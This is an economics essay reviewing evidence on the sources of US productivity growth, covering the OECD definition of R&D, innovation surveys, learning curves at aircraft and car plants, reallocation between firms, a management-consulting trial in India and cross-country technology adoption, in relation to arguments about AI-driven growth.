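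Jones can reasonably reply that official statistics count too little as research. Starting a new firm takes a lot of experimenting that rarely counts as R&D. The US definition also emphasises work that needs the equivalent of a four-year degree, so it probably excluded the early work of Steve Jobs and Bill Gates. Counting such work as research would make it more plausible that research causes most TFP growth, but the one-fifth figure covers only formal R&D.

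### Telling the theory from its rivals

The historical record is strong evidence against Romer's original equation. Research intensity in Jones's five countries rose more than fourfold between 1950 and 1993, but US growth did not increase. Later theorists tried to save the equation by arguing that growth depends on research per product, which could stay constant if the number of products rises with the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues chose their cases partly to test this argument, and the fall in research productivity for individual products such as corn and computer chips counts against it.

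Learning by doing is harder to rule out. Jones notes that Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model, in which firms learn by investing in new equipment, also makes long-run growth depend on population growth. Almost any model with increasing returns has this property, so a link between population and economic growth can't show that researchers cause the growth. Romer criticised Arrow's model for assuming a fixed ratio of knowledge to capital and for excluding deliberate research. These are good reasons to think that learning by doing doesn't explain all growth, but they don't show that its contribution is small.

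Two studies of migration suggest that increasing returns are larger than Jones assumes. One uses European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920 and estimates an elasticity of income per person with respect to population of 0.7 to 1.3. The other uses the settlement of East Germans in West Germany after the Second World War and finds 0.89, whereas Jones uses one third. He suggests that the studies may partly measure activity that moved between regions, which adds nothing to the national total. If relocation doesn't explain the whole difference, larger populations may raise productivity in ways that don't involve research, which Erdil and Barnett's argument about automating labour requires.

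A better test would change only research and track productivity for many years. The studies of tax credits and government appropriations come closest. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate an elasticity of 0.11 for civilian government research. For private research, applying the 58 percent social return found by Lucking and colleagues to an R&D stock worth about 19 percent of output also gives 0.11. Adding the two gives an elasticity of about 0.22, midway between the 0.12 of Erdil and Barnett and the 0.3 that follows from attributing all TFP growth to research. The sum is rough because it combines different measures of research, but neither estimate assumes that research causes all TFP growth.

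The number of researchers has grown more slowly since 2003, which provides another test of the theory. The theory implies that this slowdown should eventually reduce long-run US growth by about a third, and with β at 3, much of the decline should appear within a decade or two. But the prediction depends on how Chinese researchers are counted. With Chinese and Russian researchers included, growth in the number of researchers fell only from 3.2 to 3.0 percent, and nobody knows how much of China's research produces new knowledge for the world and how much helps China catch up.

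### A small share and a decisive role

Jones's accounts show that a factor can determine the long-run growth rate but contribute little to growth in a particular period. Population growth is the only permanent source of growth in his theory, yet it contributed only 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of annual growth after 1950. Similarly, R&D could have contributed a fifth of labour productivity growth since 1988 even if growth would eventually stop without it.

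The effects of research also take a long time to appear. Jones calculated what would have happened to productivity if research intensity had stopped rising in 1950. With an elasticity of 0.2, productivity would have been 17 to 32 percent below its trend fifty years later, depending on how much researchers duplicate one another's work. With the larger shortfall, productivity would have risen by about 40 percent instead of roughly doubling.

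The theory gives Erdil and Barnett's opponents less support than one might expect when research is compared with other work. Jones's elasticity of one third means that 1 percent more research raises output by a third of a percent, including the effect of the capital that new ideas induce. Counted the same way, 1 percent more of all other labour raises output by about 1 percent. A given percentage increase in research therefore has about a third of the effect of the same increase in other labour, even in a theory that treats ideas as the only way to sustain growth and credits researchers with all of them.

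## Surveys and plant histories of innovation outside R&D

Erdil and Barnett attribute about half of US TFP growth to R&D, which leaves the other half to be explained. Innovation surveys and factory records show that firms constantly improve their products and methods without doing anything official statisticians would call research. This makes it more plausible that formal R&D drives only a small share of growth. However, much of this uncounted work consists of finding out why something works badly and fixing it, which is similar to research.

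### What the official definition leaves out

Statisticians in many countries take their definition of R&D from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). The definition covers creative and systematic work done to add to the stock of knowledge or devise new applications of it. The work must aim at new findings, start from ideas that aren't obvious and have an uncertain outcome. Someone must also plan and budget for it, and others must be able to reproduce the results.

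For a company, a finding is new only if nobody else in the industry already uses it, so copying or reverse engineering a competitor's product doesn't count. Knowledge that stays in people's heads doesn't count either, which rules out most of the skill that workers pick up on the job. Many activities fall partly inside the definition and partly outside it:

| Activity | Counts as R&D | Does not count |
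|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | Building and testing them to improve the design | Making more copies once the tests succeed |
| Design | Design needed during research | Design for the production process |
| Tooling up | Work that leads to new methods or better machinery | Preparing equipment for mass production |
| Trouble-shooting | Problems that turn out to need further research | Finding faults and making minor modifications |
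| Software | New algorithms, languages and encryption techniques | Adding features with known methods, routine debugging |
| Customising software | Changes that significantly improve the base program | All other customisation |

Reorganising a warehouse along familiar lines would also fail the novelty test, as would training staff in known methods.

These rules partly answer Patel's question about the process engineers at TSMC. In the OECD's example, a factory assembles a new product by automatic welding, and finding the settings that give the highest speed and efficiency doesn't count as R&D. Much of the work of raising a chip plant's yields presumably doesn't either. Such work becomes R&D when the engineers have to develop a new method.

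The OECD also treats human input as inherent to the creativity of R&D and requires every project to involve a researcher. Read literally, this definition excludes any work done by a laboratory run entirely by AI. Statisticians would have to change it before they could measure the AI-run R&D that Erdil and Barnett are arguing about.

The definition of R&D is broader than the word "research" suggests, since it includes pilot plants and the first three phases of clinical trials. But surveys can miss work that qualifies. Small engineering firms, for example, often have no research department and file their R&D under "design and drawing".

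### Firms that innovate without R&D

The EU's Community Innovation Survey asks firms with at least ten workers about new products and methods over the previous three years. According to Eurostat's *Innovation profiles of enterprises* (2025), 51 percent of firms introduced or worked on an innovation between 2020 and 2022. Only 24 percent did any R&D or paid someone else to do it, so more than half of the innovating firms did neither.

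| What the firm did | Share of all firms | Share of these firms doing R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Developed a product new to its market | 11% | 72% |
| Developed a product that competitors already offered | 13% | 55% |
| Developed only new business processes | 19% | 24% |
| Introduced only innovations that others had developed | 5% | 15% |
| Worked on innovations but introduced none | 4% | 66% |
| Nothing | 49% | 0% |

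The last column covers only 12 countries, but the two columns together suggest that about half of the innovators without R&D developed only new business processes, such as production methods, logistics and administration.

*How firms innovate* (Huang, Arundel and Hollanders, 2010) used an earlier wave of the survey, covering 15 countries, and found that almost half of innovative firms did no R&D in-house. Firms tended to innovate without in-house R&D if they were weak at developing things themselves and got their information from suppliers and competitors. Firms that introduced new products, learned from customers and universities, or applied for patents were more likely to do R&D.

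Because these firms rely on suppliers, counting them overstates the evidence against the importance of R&D. A bakery that buys a better oven has innovated without doing research, but the oven maker may have done a lot. Many of the other innovations are new only to the firm that introduces them, and the idea could have come from a competitor's laboratory.

Counting firms also gives a small workshop the same weight as a carmaker. Among firms with 250 or more workers, 78 percent innovate and 56 percent do R&D, so only about 28 percent of the large innovators do no R&D. The share of innovators that do R&D also varies by country. Statistics Finland (2010) reported that about 80 percent of innovating Finnish firms did or commissioned R&D between 2006 and 2008.

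Spending figures can make R&D look dominant, but they depend on what firms record as innovation spending. If a process engineer spends an afternoon working on a machine that keeps jamming, the firm probably records the cost as production. Ireland's Central Statistics Office also warns that such figures vary greatly from year to year. It found that in-house R&D made up 82 percent of firms' innovation spending in 2020, up from about 55 percent in 2018.

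R&D surveys capture a smaller share of innovation when it is defined more broadly. The Innovation Research Caucus' *Uncovering Hidden Innovators* (2026) counted any British firm that appeared in at least one of several data sources as an innovator. The official business R&D survey identified 2 to 8 percent of these firms. Coverage improved in 2022 after the statistical office changed the survey, so part of the gap comes from sampling, and the figures are poor evidence of how many firms do no research.

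Firms that do research seem to get more out of their innovations. In *Small and Medium-sized Enterprises (SMEs) in Germany*, the German economic research institute ZEW reports this pattern for smaller firms and finds that continuous research works best alongside staff development and outside partners. As with the studies that Comin criticised, good management may explain both the research and the greater gains from innovation.

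### Thirty years of rayon

Surveys can show how many firms innovate, but measuring how much an innovation saves requires cost records from individual plants. For *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, Hollander (1965) had free access to thirty years of detailed costs from several Du Pont rayon plants, to much of the investment data, and to the people who had run the plants. He estimated how much of the fall in costs came from technical change and how much from economies of scale. He also examined which technical changes had required investment and where the new technology came from.

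Technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the productivity gains. Later economists cite the book mainly for attributing much of the saving to minor technical changes, many too small for anyone outside the plant to notice. This fits Erdil and Barnett's view that much progress happens on the factory floor.

This progress may not have been independent of research. Du Pont had large laboratories, and some of the minor changes may have begun there. Minor changes also need a major one to improve on, and the savings from adjusting a particular rayon process must eventually run out. A plant's records can show where the savings appeared, but not how long they would have continued without new processes from elsewhere.

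### Learning curves

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how the labour needed to build an aircraft fell as a factory built more of them. Economists have since found similar patterns in many industries. They usually write the relationship, called a learning curve, as:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

Suppose the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of work and each doubling of the total built cuts the hours by 20 percent. Since 2^(−b) must equal 0.8, b is about 0.32:

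| Aircraft | Hours of work |
|---|---|
| 1st | 100,000 |
| 2nd | 80,000 |
| 4th | 64,000 |
| 8th | 51,200 |
| 100th | about 22,700 |

At a constant rate of production, each doubling of total production takes twice as long as the one before. A factory that builds 100 aircraft a year goes from a total of 100 to 200 in one year but needs two more years to reach 400. To keep costs falling at a steady pace, total production must keep growing by a constant percentage, as research effort must in semi-endogenous growth theory.

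Learning curves therefore support Erdil and Besiroglu's argument that automating labour would speed up growth. A factory that has built 1,000 aircraft needs ten years to double its total at 100 a year, but one year if AI workers let it build 1,000 a year.

But the curve probably overstates how much firms learn. If b were 0.32 across the whole economy and cumulative output grew by 2.5 percent a year, learning would add 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth. That would account for all US TFP growth since 1988, leaving nothing for R&D or management to explain. Either most industries learn much more slowly than aircraft factories did, or some of what looks like learning has other causes.

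Costs may fall as output rises partly because cheaper products sell better, so the lower costs raise output. Costs and cumulative output can also follow a neat curve just because both change steadily over time. The Second World War helps to separate these effects, because military needs determined how much the US government bought. Wartime production data suggest that experience and a general trend over time contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

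Another problem is unrecorded investment. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, re-examined a standard example of learning by doing, the cargo ships that American yards mass-produced during World War II. At Calship, one of the largest yards, he found that output per worker rose along with capital per worker. Quality also fell, measured by the risk of fractures serious enough to threaten the crew. Increased capital, lower quality, new production technology and changes in capacity use together explained virtually all of the gain in output per worker. In the version published in 2001, Thompson claimed only that hidden capital investment explained part of the apparent learning.

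His work is good evidence that experience doesn't explain the whole curve. But the yards had to work out the new production methods, and that may have been a form of learning. Hidden capital is less likely to explain the gains at an ironworks in Horndal, Sweden. It had no new investment for 15 years, yet its output per hour rose by about 2 percent a year, roughly as fast as in the US economy since 1988.

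### What a car plant learned

Who learned what can't be determined from cumulative output alone. Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) investigated this in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, using an American car assembly plant's records of problems at hundreds of points on the line for nearly 200,000 cars. The plant had just redesigned its car and reorganised production into teams. Its equipment then stayed essentially the same for the year, so hidden investment of the kind Thompson found is an unlikely explanation.

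The plant began with about 70 defects per car. Eight weeks later there were about 20, and by the end of the year around 10. Each doubling of the number of cars built reduced defects by about 19 percent. When Levitt and colleagues controlled for production, they found no further improvement over time.

Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of the learning was in the plant's equipment and organisation, for instance in adjusted tools and redesigned workstations, rather than in its workers. A second shift started seven weeks after the first and had slightly fewer defects from the beginning, though its workers had spent only a week watching the first shift. Absences also made little difference to quality.

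Experienced workers still had trouble with a new product. When the plant introduced a second version of the car, defects in that version started high and took four weeks to fall to the first version's level. A third version still had twice as many defects as the others at the end of the year. While the plant was getting the third version into production, defects in the first rose by almost 30 percent, perhaps because the new version's problems took resources away from the first.

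This looks more like organised problem-solving than like skill that comes automatically with practice. Separate quality audits support this reading, because the most serious faults declined fastest. Levitt and colleagues write that experience gives managers an opportunity to make gains but does not itself cause them. They also mention a model in which a firm divides its time between producing and learning. In that model, costs fall as cumulative output rises, but the time spent learning causes the fall.

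War factories seem to have behaved similarly. When military orders surged, plants took steps to raise productivity, and the gains were especially large at plants already using their workers and machines intensively. Producing more gave plants a reason to look for better methods, but people still had to find them.

The car plant also shows how quickly the gains from one design can run out. It had built the previous model for more than six years, and defects hardly changed in the last year. A plant like this needs new designs to keep learning, and some of those come from formal R&D. But the record covers one factory in an unusual year, and it measures defects rather than costs.

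### Paying for improvements other than research

One edition of the OECD's *Frascati Manual* places R&D within a wider category of "intangible investment", which also includes spending on software, training and organisation. Growth accountants traditionally treated most of this spending as a running cost. Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel changed that in an influential series of papers in the 2000s. They reasoned that a firm is investing when it pays to train its staff or reorganise its work and benefits for years afterwards, just as it is when it buys a machine.

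They therefore added software, design, training, brands and organisational improvements to the capital stock, along with R&D. Scientific R&D made up only a minority of the total. Counting the rest raised measured output and investment, made capital deepening the main source of US labour productivity growth and reduced the role of TFP.

For example, suppose the owners of these other intangibles receive 10 percent of income, and the stock grows 2 percentage points a year faster than hours worked. By the usual formula, the stock contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points to labour productivity growth. If it were left out of the accounts, much of this contribution would appear as TFP, and someone who had already subtracted R&D might conclude that firms had made the improvement without investing in it.

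Firms evidently spend a lot on some sources of TFP other than R&D. This casts doubt on Erdil and Barnett's check against investment spending, which assumes that such sources are hard to invest in directly. But it also supports their broader view, because a company that wants to become more productive can buy many things besides research. The method is limited because the amount of spending doesn't show what it achieved. A new brand, for instance, may only take customers from an old one.

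### Problem-solving outside the laboratory

Formal R&D could account for a small share of growth while deliberate problem-solving accounts for a much larger one. The table starts from the two earlier estimates of R&D's share, 21 percent in the original sum and 33 percent with direct returns and the higher spillovers. It then adds different portions of the TFP growth that each estimate leaves unexplained, but leaves out any capital that improvements from problem-solving bring in.

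| Source counted | Original sum | With higher returns to R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Formal R&D only | 21% | 33% |
| Plus half of the remaining TFP growth | 32% | 41% |
| Plus all of the remaining TFP growth | 42% | 48% |

The last row is too high, because TFP also includes measurement error and the movement of workers between firms. The middle row is only an illustration, since none of these studies measures how much TFP growth comes from problem-solving. But the true figure could easily be 50% larger than the share of formal R&D.

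The implications for AI depend on what limits improvement in factories and offices. If they improve mainly by producing more, broad automation is the better way to speed up progress. Defects at the car plant fell as it built more cars, and thinking alone could not have revealed in July every fault that appeared on the line in August. AI systems that did the ordinary work would generate far more production experience and might notice the faults themselves.

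If the shortage is of people who can work out what is wrong, research-like thinking is more valuable than Erdil and Barnett's figure of one-fifth implies. The car plant already recorded thousands of operations on each vehicle, but the stations with the most defects early in the year mostly still had the most at the end. An AI that could analyse those records and propose repairs might have reduced defects sooner, without an increase in production. A test of which shortage matters more would give some plants extra engineers while holding their output constant. Neither the plant histories nor the surveys include such a test.

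Even on the second view, most of the thinking would happen outside laboratories. A million AI engineers in factories, warehouses and hospitals would be doing something close to research, but they would need access to the machines and records of ordinary businesses, and someone would have to carry out the changes they proposed. This could fairly count as both broad automation, in Erdil and Barnett's sense, and Amodei's geniuses at work.

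## Firm records and experiments on reallocation and management

An economy can become more productive even if no firm improves, as long as workers and capital move to the firms that use them best. Economists call this reallocation. Firm records suggest that it has contributed a lot to growth, and an experiment in India shows that well-known management methods can also raise productivity. Both findings support Erdil and Barnett's view that much TFP growth comes from outside R&D. However, workers and customers often move to a firm because it has innovated, so some of the growth that economists attribute to reallocation began with research.

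### Two firms and no new technology

Suppose two bakeries employ 50 people each. Workers at the first bake 20 loaves an hour, and workers at the second, which is badly organised, bake 10. Together they bake 1,500 loaves an hour, or 15 per worker. If 20 people move from the second bakery to the first and bake as much as their new colleagues, the total becomes:

(70 × 20) + (30 × 10) = 1,700 loaves, or 17 per worker

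Productivity has risen by 13 percent, although neither bakery has changed its methods. If capital per worker stays the same, a growth accountant would record the whole gain as TFP growth. Spread over ten years, it would add about 1.3 percentage points a year. But moving workers can raise output per worker to at most 33 percent above its starting level, which would happen if everyone moved to the first bakery.

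The example assumes that there are enough ovens for the newcomers. In practice, the gain depends on what one more worker or machine would add at each firm, which can differ from the firm's average. Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, imagine two firms with identical technology. One has political connections and borrows cheaply from a state bank, while the other pays high interest to informal lenders. The connected firm keeps buying machines until the last one adds very little, while its rival lacks machines that would add a lot. Moving capital to the rival would raise total output, even though both firms use the same technology.

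### Plants that open, close and grow

To measure reallocation in the United States, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, used Census Bureau records of manufacturing plants. They divided the productivity growth of each industry between 1977 and 1987 into improvements at surviving plants, shifts of activity between those plants, and the replacement of closed plants by new ones. TFP rose by about 10 percent over the decade in the average industry. The table shows how much of the growth came from each source:

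| Source | TFP, first method | TFP, second method | Output per hour, first method | Output per hour, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement within surviving plants | 48% | 65% | 77% | 70% |
| Shifts between surviving plants | −8% | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| Plants that improved and grew together | 34% | – | −14% | – |
| New plants replacing closed ones | 26% | 25% | 29% | 30% |

The first method weights surviving plants by their size in 1977, and the second by their average size over the two years. The second method is less sensitive to errors in the records, but it counts some reallocation as improvement within plants. The third row is negative for output per hour because plants that raised output per hour tended to cut their workforce.

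Replacing closed plants with new ones contributes about a quarter of TFP growth under either method. Foster and colleagues stress that this is more than the plants' size would suggest, since the closed plants had produced 22 percent of output in 1977 and the new ones produced 21 percent in 1987. But the excess is small. New plants were about 14 percent more productive than the plants that had closed, while surviving plants improved by 10 percent. Most of the quarter therefore reflects a general improvement that new and surviving plants shared, and that improvement may have come from new technology.

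The results also depend on the period. By the second method, improvement within plants accounts for about 80 percent of TFP growth in upturns and about half in downturns, because recessions shrink or close weak plants. Foster and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of several countries, in which this share ranged from 23 to 100 percent.

Reallocation mattered more in car repair, a service industry they examined. Output per worker rose by only 2.4 percent between 1987 and 1992, and the replacement of closed shops by new ones accounted for more than all of it. The shops that closed had been 16 percent less productive than the survivors, whose productivity hardly changed.

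Technology may have caused some of these closures. The share of cars with electronic transmissions rose from 20 percent in 1990 to 80 percent in 1995, according to a trade magazine, and repairing them required expensive diagnostic tools. If weak shops closed because they couldn't afford the tools, the gain would be counted as reallocation even though the carmakers' engineering work had led to it.

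Baqaee and Farhi (2017) raise a more basic objection in *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium*, which is that decompositions of this kind find reallocation effects even in a perfectly efficient economy. In such an economy, one more worker adds the same value everywhere, so moving a few workers between plants leaves total output unchanged. But the decomposition compares average productivity, so it would record a gain whenever workers moved to a plant with a higher average. The plant records are therefore good evidence that a lot of activity moves between plants, but weaker evidence of how much growth the movement caused.

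### Misallocation in China and India

Hsieh and Klenow estimated what additional labour and capital would add at each plant. They used records of more than 100,000 Chinese firms, about 40,000 Indian plants and more than 160,000 American ones in each year of data. For each, they calculated revenue productivity, the value produced from a given bundle of labour and capital. In their model, revenue productivity should be equal across an industry, because a more efficient firm would expand, and its price would fall, until its revenue productivity matched that of other firms. They read any remaining differences as signs of obstacles such as subsidies, size limits or unequal access to credit.

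| Country and year | Revenue productivity, 90th percentile relative to 10th | TFP gain from removing all differences | TFP gain from matching the United States in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2005 | 4.9 times | 87% | 30% |
| India, 1994 | 5.0 times | 128% | 59% |
| United States, 1997 | 3.3 times | 43% | – |

The last column is the more credible measure because it compares each country with the United States. Errors in the data also create differences between plants, but the comparison removes their effect if the errors are about equally large everywhere. In his lecture slides, Klenow (2022) summarises the result by saying that misallocation explains roughly half of the manufacturing TFP gap between China and the United States, and a third of the gap between India and the United States.

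In 1998, matching American efficiency would have raised China's TFP by 50 percent. By 2005 the potential gain had fallen to 30 percent, which implies that better allocation added about 2 percent a year to TFP, perhaps a third of the growth in Chinese industrial TFP. A country can evidently grow fast for a while by removing obstacles, but at that pace China would have used up the remaining 30 percent gain in about 13 years.

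Allocation doesn't always improve over time. In India it worsened between 1987 and 1994, which lowered productivity by nearly 2 percent a year, even though many reforms began in the late 1980s. The United States also had more to gain from better allocation in 1997 than in the other years that Hsieh and Klenow report.

These gains come from a model. The surveys record revenue, wages and capital, and Hsieh and Klenow infer physical output from revenue by assuming how readily customers switch between products. If customers switch more readily than the main version of the model assumes, the Chinese gain from removing all differences rises from 87 to 184 percent. Discarding more of the extreme observations instead lowers the gain from 87 to 69 percent.

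Other evidence suggests that some of the obstacles are real. State-owned firms in China had 41 percent lower revenue productivity than private domestic ones, as one would expect if subsidies kept weak firms going. Klenow reports that many of the differences between plants persist over time, so random errors in single years can't explain them. But he also finds that much of the American variation in value added per unit of capital is between plants of the same firm, and favouritism towards particular firms can't explain that part.

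*Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity* (Blackwood, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compares this measure with a second common measure of firm productivity for the United States. The two are highly correlated and relate similarly to firms' growth and survival. Yet the choice between them critically affects estimates of how well American manufacturing allocates resources and how much that allocation has deteriorated.

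### Market share and markups in the United States

Baqaee and Farhi make the strongest claim for the role of reallocation in recent US growth. They attribute about half of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2015 to market share moving towards high-markup firms, which charge well above their costs.

Society gains when a high-markup firm grows. Such a firm sells less than would be best for society, because its price puts off buyers who would have paid what the goods cost to make. Suppose $100 of labour makes goods that sell for $105 at one firm and $150 at another. If prices reflect what the goods are worth to buyers, moving that labour to the second firm raises the value of output by $45. Baqaee and Farhi find that the average American markup rose mainly because high-markup firms grew, rather than because firms raised their markups.

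They call their exact figures tentative. Their markup data come from listed companies, and they had to estimate the trade between firms from industry data. They also assume that markups are the only distortion in the economy. They estimated markups in three ways, with averages between 5 and 16 percent, and found a large contribution from reallocation with all three. When they treated each industry as a single firm, the contribution almost disappeared or turned negative. An older method of dividing up TFP growth, which they consider inferior, also gives a much smaller contribution for the same firms.

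Resources moved to better uses between 1997 and 2015, but the economy still fell further below the output that an ideal allocation could have produced. On the study's main measure of markups, removing all markups would have raised TFP by 3 percent in 1997 and by 13 percent in 2015.

### Opening occupations to women and Black Americans

Workers can also be in the wrong occupation. Sandra Day O'Connor, who later became a Supreme Court justice, graduated third in her class from Stanford Law School in 1952, but the only job she could get was as a legal secretary. In *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth*, Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2019) estimated how much the economy gained as such barriers fell. The share of American doctors and lawyers who were white men dropped from 94 percent in 1960 to 62 percent in 2010.

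Census records show people's occupations and earnings but not the barriers they faced. Hsieh and colleagues infer the barriers by assuming that the distribution of innate talent among women and Black men, relative to white men, did not change. If few women worked in a profession in 1960 and many did in 2010, the change must then reflect barriers or preferences. They use wages to separate the two. If women had disliked being lawyers, firms would have had to pay extra to attract them, but the data show no such pattern.

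In the main version of the model, falling barriers explain 41.5 percent of growth in market output per person between 1960 and 2010. Much of this came from women taking paid jobs, which adds to measured output without making each worker more productive. Falling barriers explain 24 percent of growth in output per worker, which is closer to the labour productivity that Erdil and Barnett try to explain. Some of that 24 percent would not count as TFP growth, because women and Black men acquired more education and skills as the barriers fell, and at least part of the resulting growth is counted in growth accounts as the contribution of a better educated workforce.

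The 41.5 percent estimate falls to about 20 percent if people choose occupations entirely by taste instead of ability. In a simpler calculation by the same economists, falling barriers account for 12 percent of growth in total output, including unpaid work at home, compared with 33 percent in the full model. They reject the simpler version because it makes an unrealistic assumption about how barriers vary between occupations.

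This source of growth is also running out. Hsieh and colleagues calculate that removing every remaining barrier in 2010 would have raised GDP by 9.9 percent. Most of the large gains came between 1970 and 2000, so only some of them fall in the period Erdil and Barnett studied, which starts in 1988.

### An experiment with management

The evidence on management includes a randomised experiment, which depends much less on a model. Between 2008 and 2011, researchers worked with 17 Indian textile firms, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*. They randomly chose plants to receive free management consulting and compared them with a control group.

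Both groups received a diagnosis of their problems, but only the treated plants got help in putting the recommendations into practice. These included daily meetings about quality, formal monitoring and clearly defined roles. The Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises trials of business policies, reports these short-run effects:

| Outcome | Effect of help with implementation |
|---|---|
| Quality defects | Down by about a third |
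| Inventory | Down by about a sixth |
| Output | Up 9.4% |
| Productivity | Up 16.6% |
| Annual profit | Up about $325,000 |

The consulting cost $75,000 per treated plant, at reduced rates, and $20,000 per control plant. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports that the productivity gain was 17 percent in the first year and that adopting the practices led firms to open more plants within three years.

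They conclude that lack of information was the main reason firms had not adopted these profitable methods earlier. Competition had not driven out badly managed firms because the owners of better ones had little time to manage additional plants. But control plants, which received only a diagnosis of their faults, typically did not adopt the more complex practices. Cheap advice from AI might therefore achieve less than AI that also did some of the managing.

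The trial is small, but it is good evidence that productivity can rise without formal R&D, since methods already common elsewhere would not meet the OECD's test of novelty. In the version that Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) circulated two years earlier, the productivity gain was 11 percent.

The result doesn't carry over directly to American growth, because a firm that already holds quality meetings gains nothing from being told to start them. By a rough calculation, if American firms producing half of the country's output had each made a one-off productivity gain of 17 percent between 1988 and 2022, annual productivity growth would have been about 0.24 points higher. That is more than half of the 0.4 points of TFP growth that Erdil and Barnett attribute to causes other than R&D. The trial can't show whether American firms improved this much, but it makes a contribution of that size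 from better management plausible.

### Reallocation that begins with innovation

If reallocation caused half of US TFP growth, it contributed about 0.4 of the 0.8 percentage points a year. Erdil and Barnett's estimate for R&D is another 0.4, which would leave nothing for management, learning by doing or problem-solving in factories. With the higher estimates of spillovers, research contributes about 0.5 points, and the two together exceed 0.8. Either some of these estimates are too high, or the contributions of reallocation and research overlap.

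An example in Baqaee and Farhi shows how this could happen. Two firms have different markups, and the one with the higher markup becomes more productive. Customers and workers move to it, although neither firm changes its markup. The accounts count the direct improvement as technology and the gain from this movement as better allocation, even though the improvement caused the movement. If research caused the improvement, Fieldhouse and Mertens's method would attribute both gains to research, because it tracks the productivity of the whole business sector after a change in research funding.

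Economists have long expected this pattern. Joseph Schumpeter used the term "creative destruction" in 1942 for the way new products and methods displace old ones. In a model Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published in 1992, firms do research to win a monopoly that lasts until somebody else's innovation makes their own obsolete. Growth in such models requires resources to move, but nothing would keep them moving if innovation stopped.

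The American steel industry shows how hard it is to separate the two. During the 1970s and 1980s, steelmaking shifted from large integrated mills to mini-mills. Some old plants closed, new ones opened, and many survivors installed new equipment and cut jobs. The average steelworker worked in a plant with 7,000 employees in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985. Yet using their first method, Foster and colleagues attribute 93 percent of the industry's growth in output per hour to improvement within surviving plants. Depending on the industry, the effects of a new technology can appear either as reallocation or as improvement within plants.

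Growth is also concentrated in a few industries, which makes it unlikely that reallocation and management explain most of it without technology. Baily (2023), in *Lessons from a Career in Productivity Research*, notes that high-tech manufacturing, where firms do a lot of research, contributed a lot to US TFP growth. He also concludes that intense competition is good for productivity, which could be because it encourages innovation, shifts business to better firms, or both.

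Reallocation could raise productivity for some time without new research. At 0.4 points a year, it would take about 30 years to exhaust the 13 percent gain that Baqaee and Farhi calculate for removing all markups. But this would require resources to keep moving toward the ideal allocation, and American allocation has been falling further behind it.

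## Cross-country evidence on adopting existing technology

Most countries do little research, yet some of them have grown far faster than the countries that do most of it, largely by adopting technology invented elsewhere. Differences in how early and how widely countries use technology explain much of the income gap between them. This fits Erdil and Barnett's view that research is only one of several things growth needs. But somebody had to invent the technology these countries adopted, so this isn't evidence that research contributes little to global growth.

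### How a follower can outgrow the leader

Catch-up growth is growth from adopting technology and methods already in use elsewhere. Suppose improvements in the best technology in use anywhere, which economists call the frontier, raise output per hour by 2 percent a year. A poor country that always uses the methods of 50 years ago also grows by 2 percent a year, but its output per hour is only 37 percent of that of a country at the frontier. If it cuts the delay from 50 years to 10 over the next 40 years, it adopts 80 years of progress in those 40 years and grows by about 4 percent a year without inventing anything. Once the delay stops shrinking, growth falls back to 2 percent.

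Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did even better. Sarel (1995) calculated in *Growth in East Asia* that the average South Korean in 1990 was 638 percent richer than their parents were in 1960. Outside Asia, the average gain was 72 percent.

### Delays in adoption

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated these delays, or adoption lags, for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The technologies range from steamships to the internet, and countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. (Comin also argued that small research budgets imply a small contribution from R&D.)

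Records often start too late to show when a technology first arrived, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from how its use grew. Use tends to rise steeply at first and then more slowly, so a country where it is still rising steeply probably started recently. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) date the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The Japanese date is unreliable because the Second World War destroyed most of the merchant fleet, which the model can't account for. The method gave plausible and precise dates for about two thirds of the combinations of country and technology.

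To convert delays into income, they use the formula:

income gap (in logs) = [TFP growth ÷ (1 − capital share)] × extra years of delay

With TFP growth of 1.4 percent a year and a capital share of 0.3, each year of delay in adopting technology lowers a country's income by about 2 percent, including the effect of losing the capital that better technology would have brought in. A country that adopts every technology 30 years later than the United States would therefore be about 45 percent poorer. Comin and Hobijn compared such predictions with actual incomes and concluded that adoption lags explain at least a quarter of the income differences between countries.

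The estimate of one quarter could be too low because data on old technologies, which spread slowly, are often missing for poor countries. It could also be too high if countries adopt late because they are poor. The model rules this out by assuming that a larger market raises the costs and benefits of adoption equally.

### Differences in use

A technology can reach a country early and still be rare there decades later. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, therefore estimated both the delay and the intensity of use, which is how much a country uses a technology after it arrives, allowing for the country's income. They studied 25 technologies in 139 countries. The averages below include Western countries, so the figures for the rest of the world alone would be worse:

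| Technology | Year of invention | Average delay (years) | Intensity of use (Western average = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 | 72% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Synthetic fibres | 1931 | 29 | 47% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

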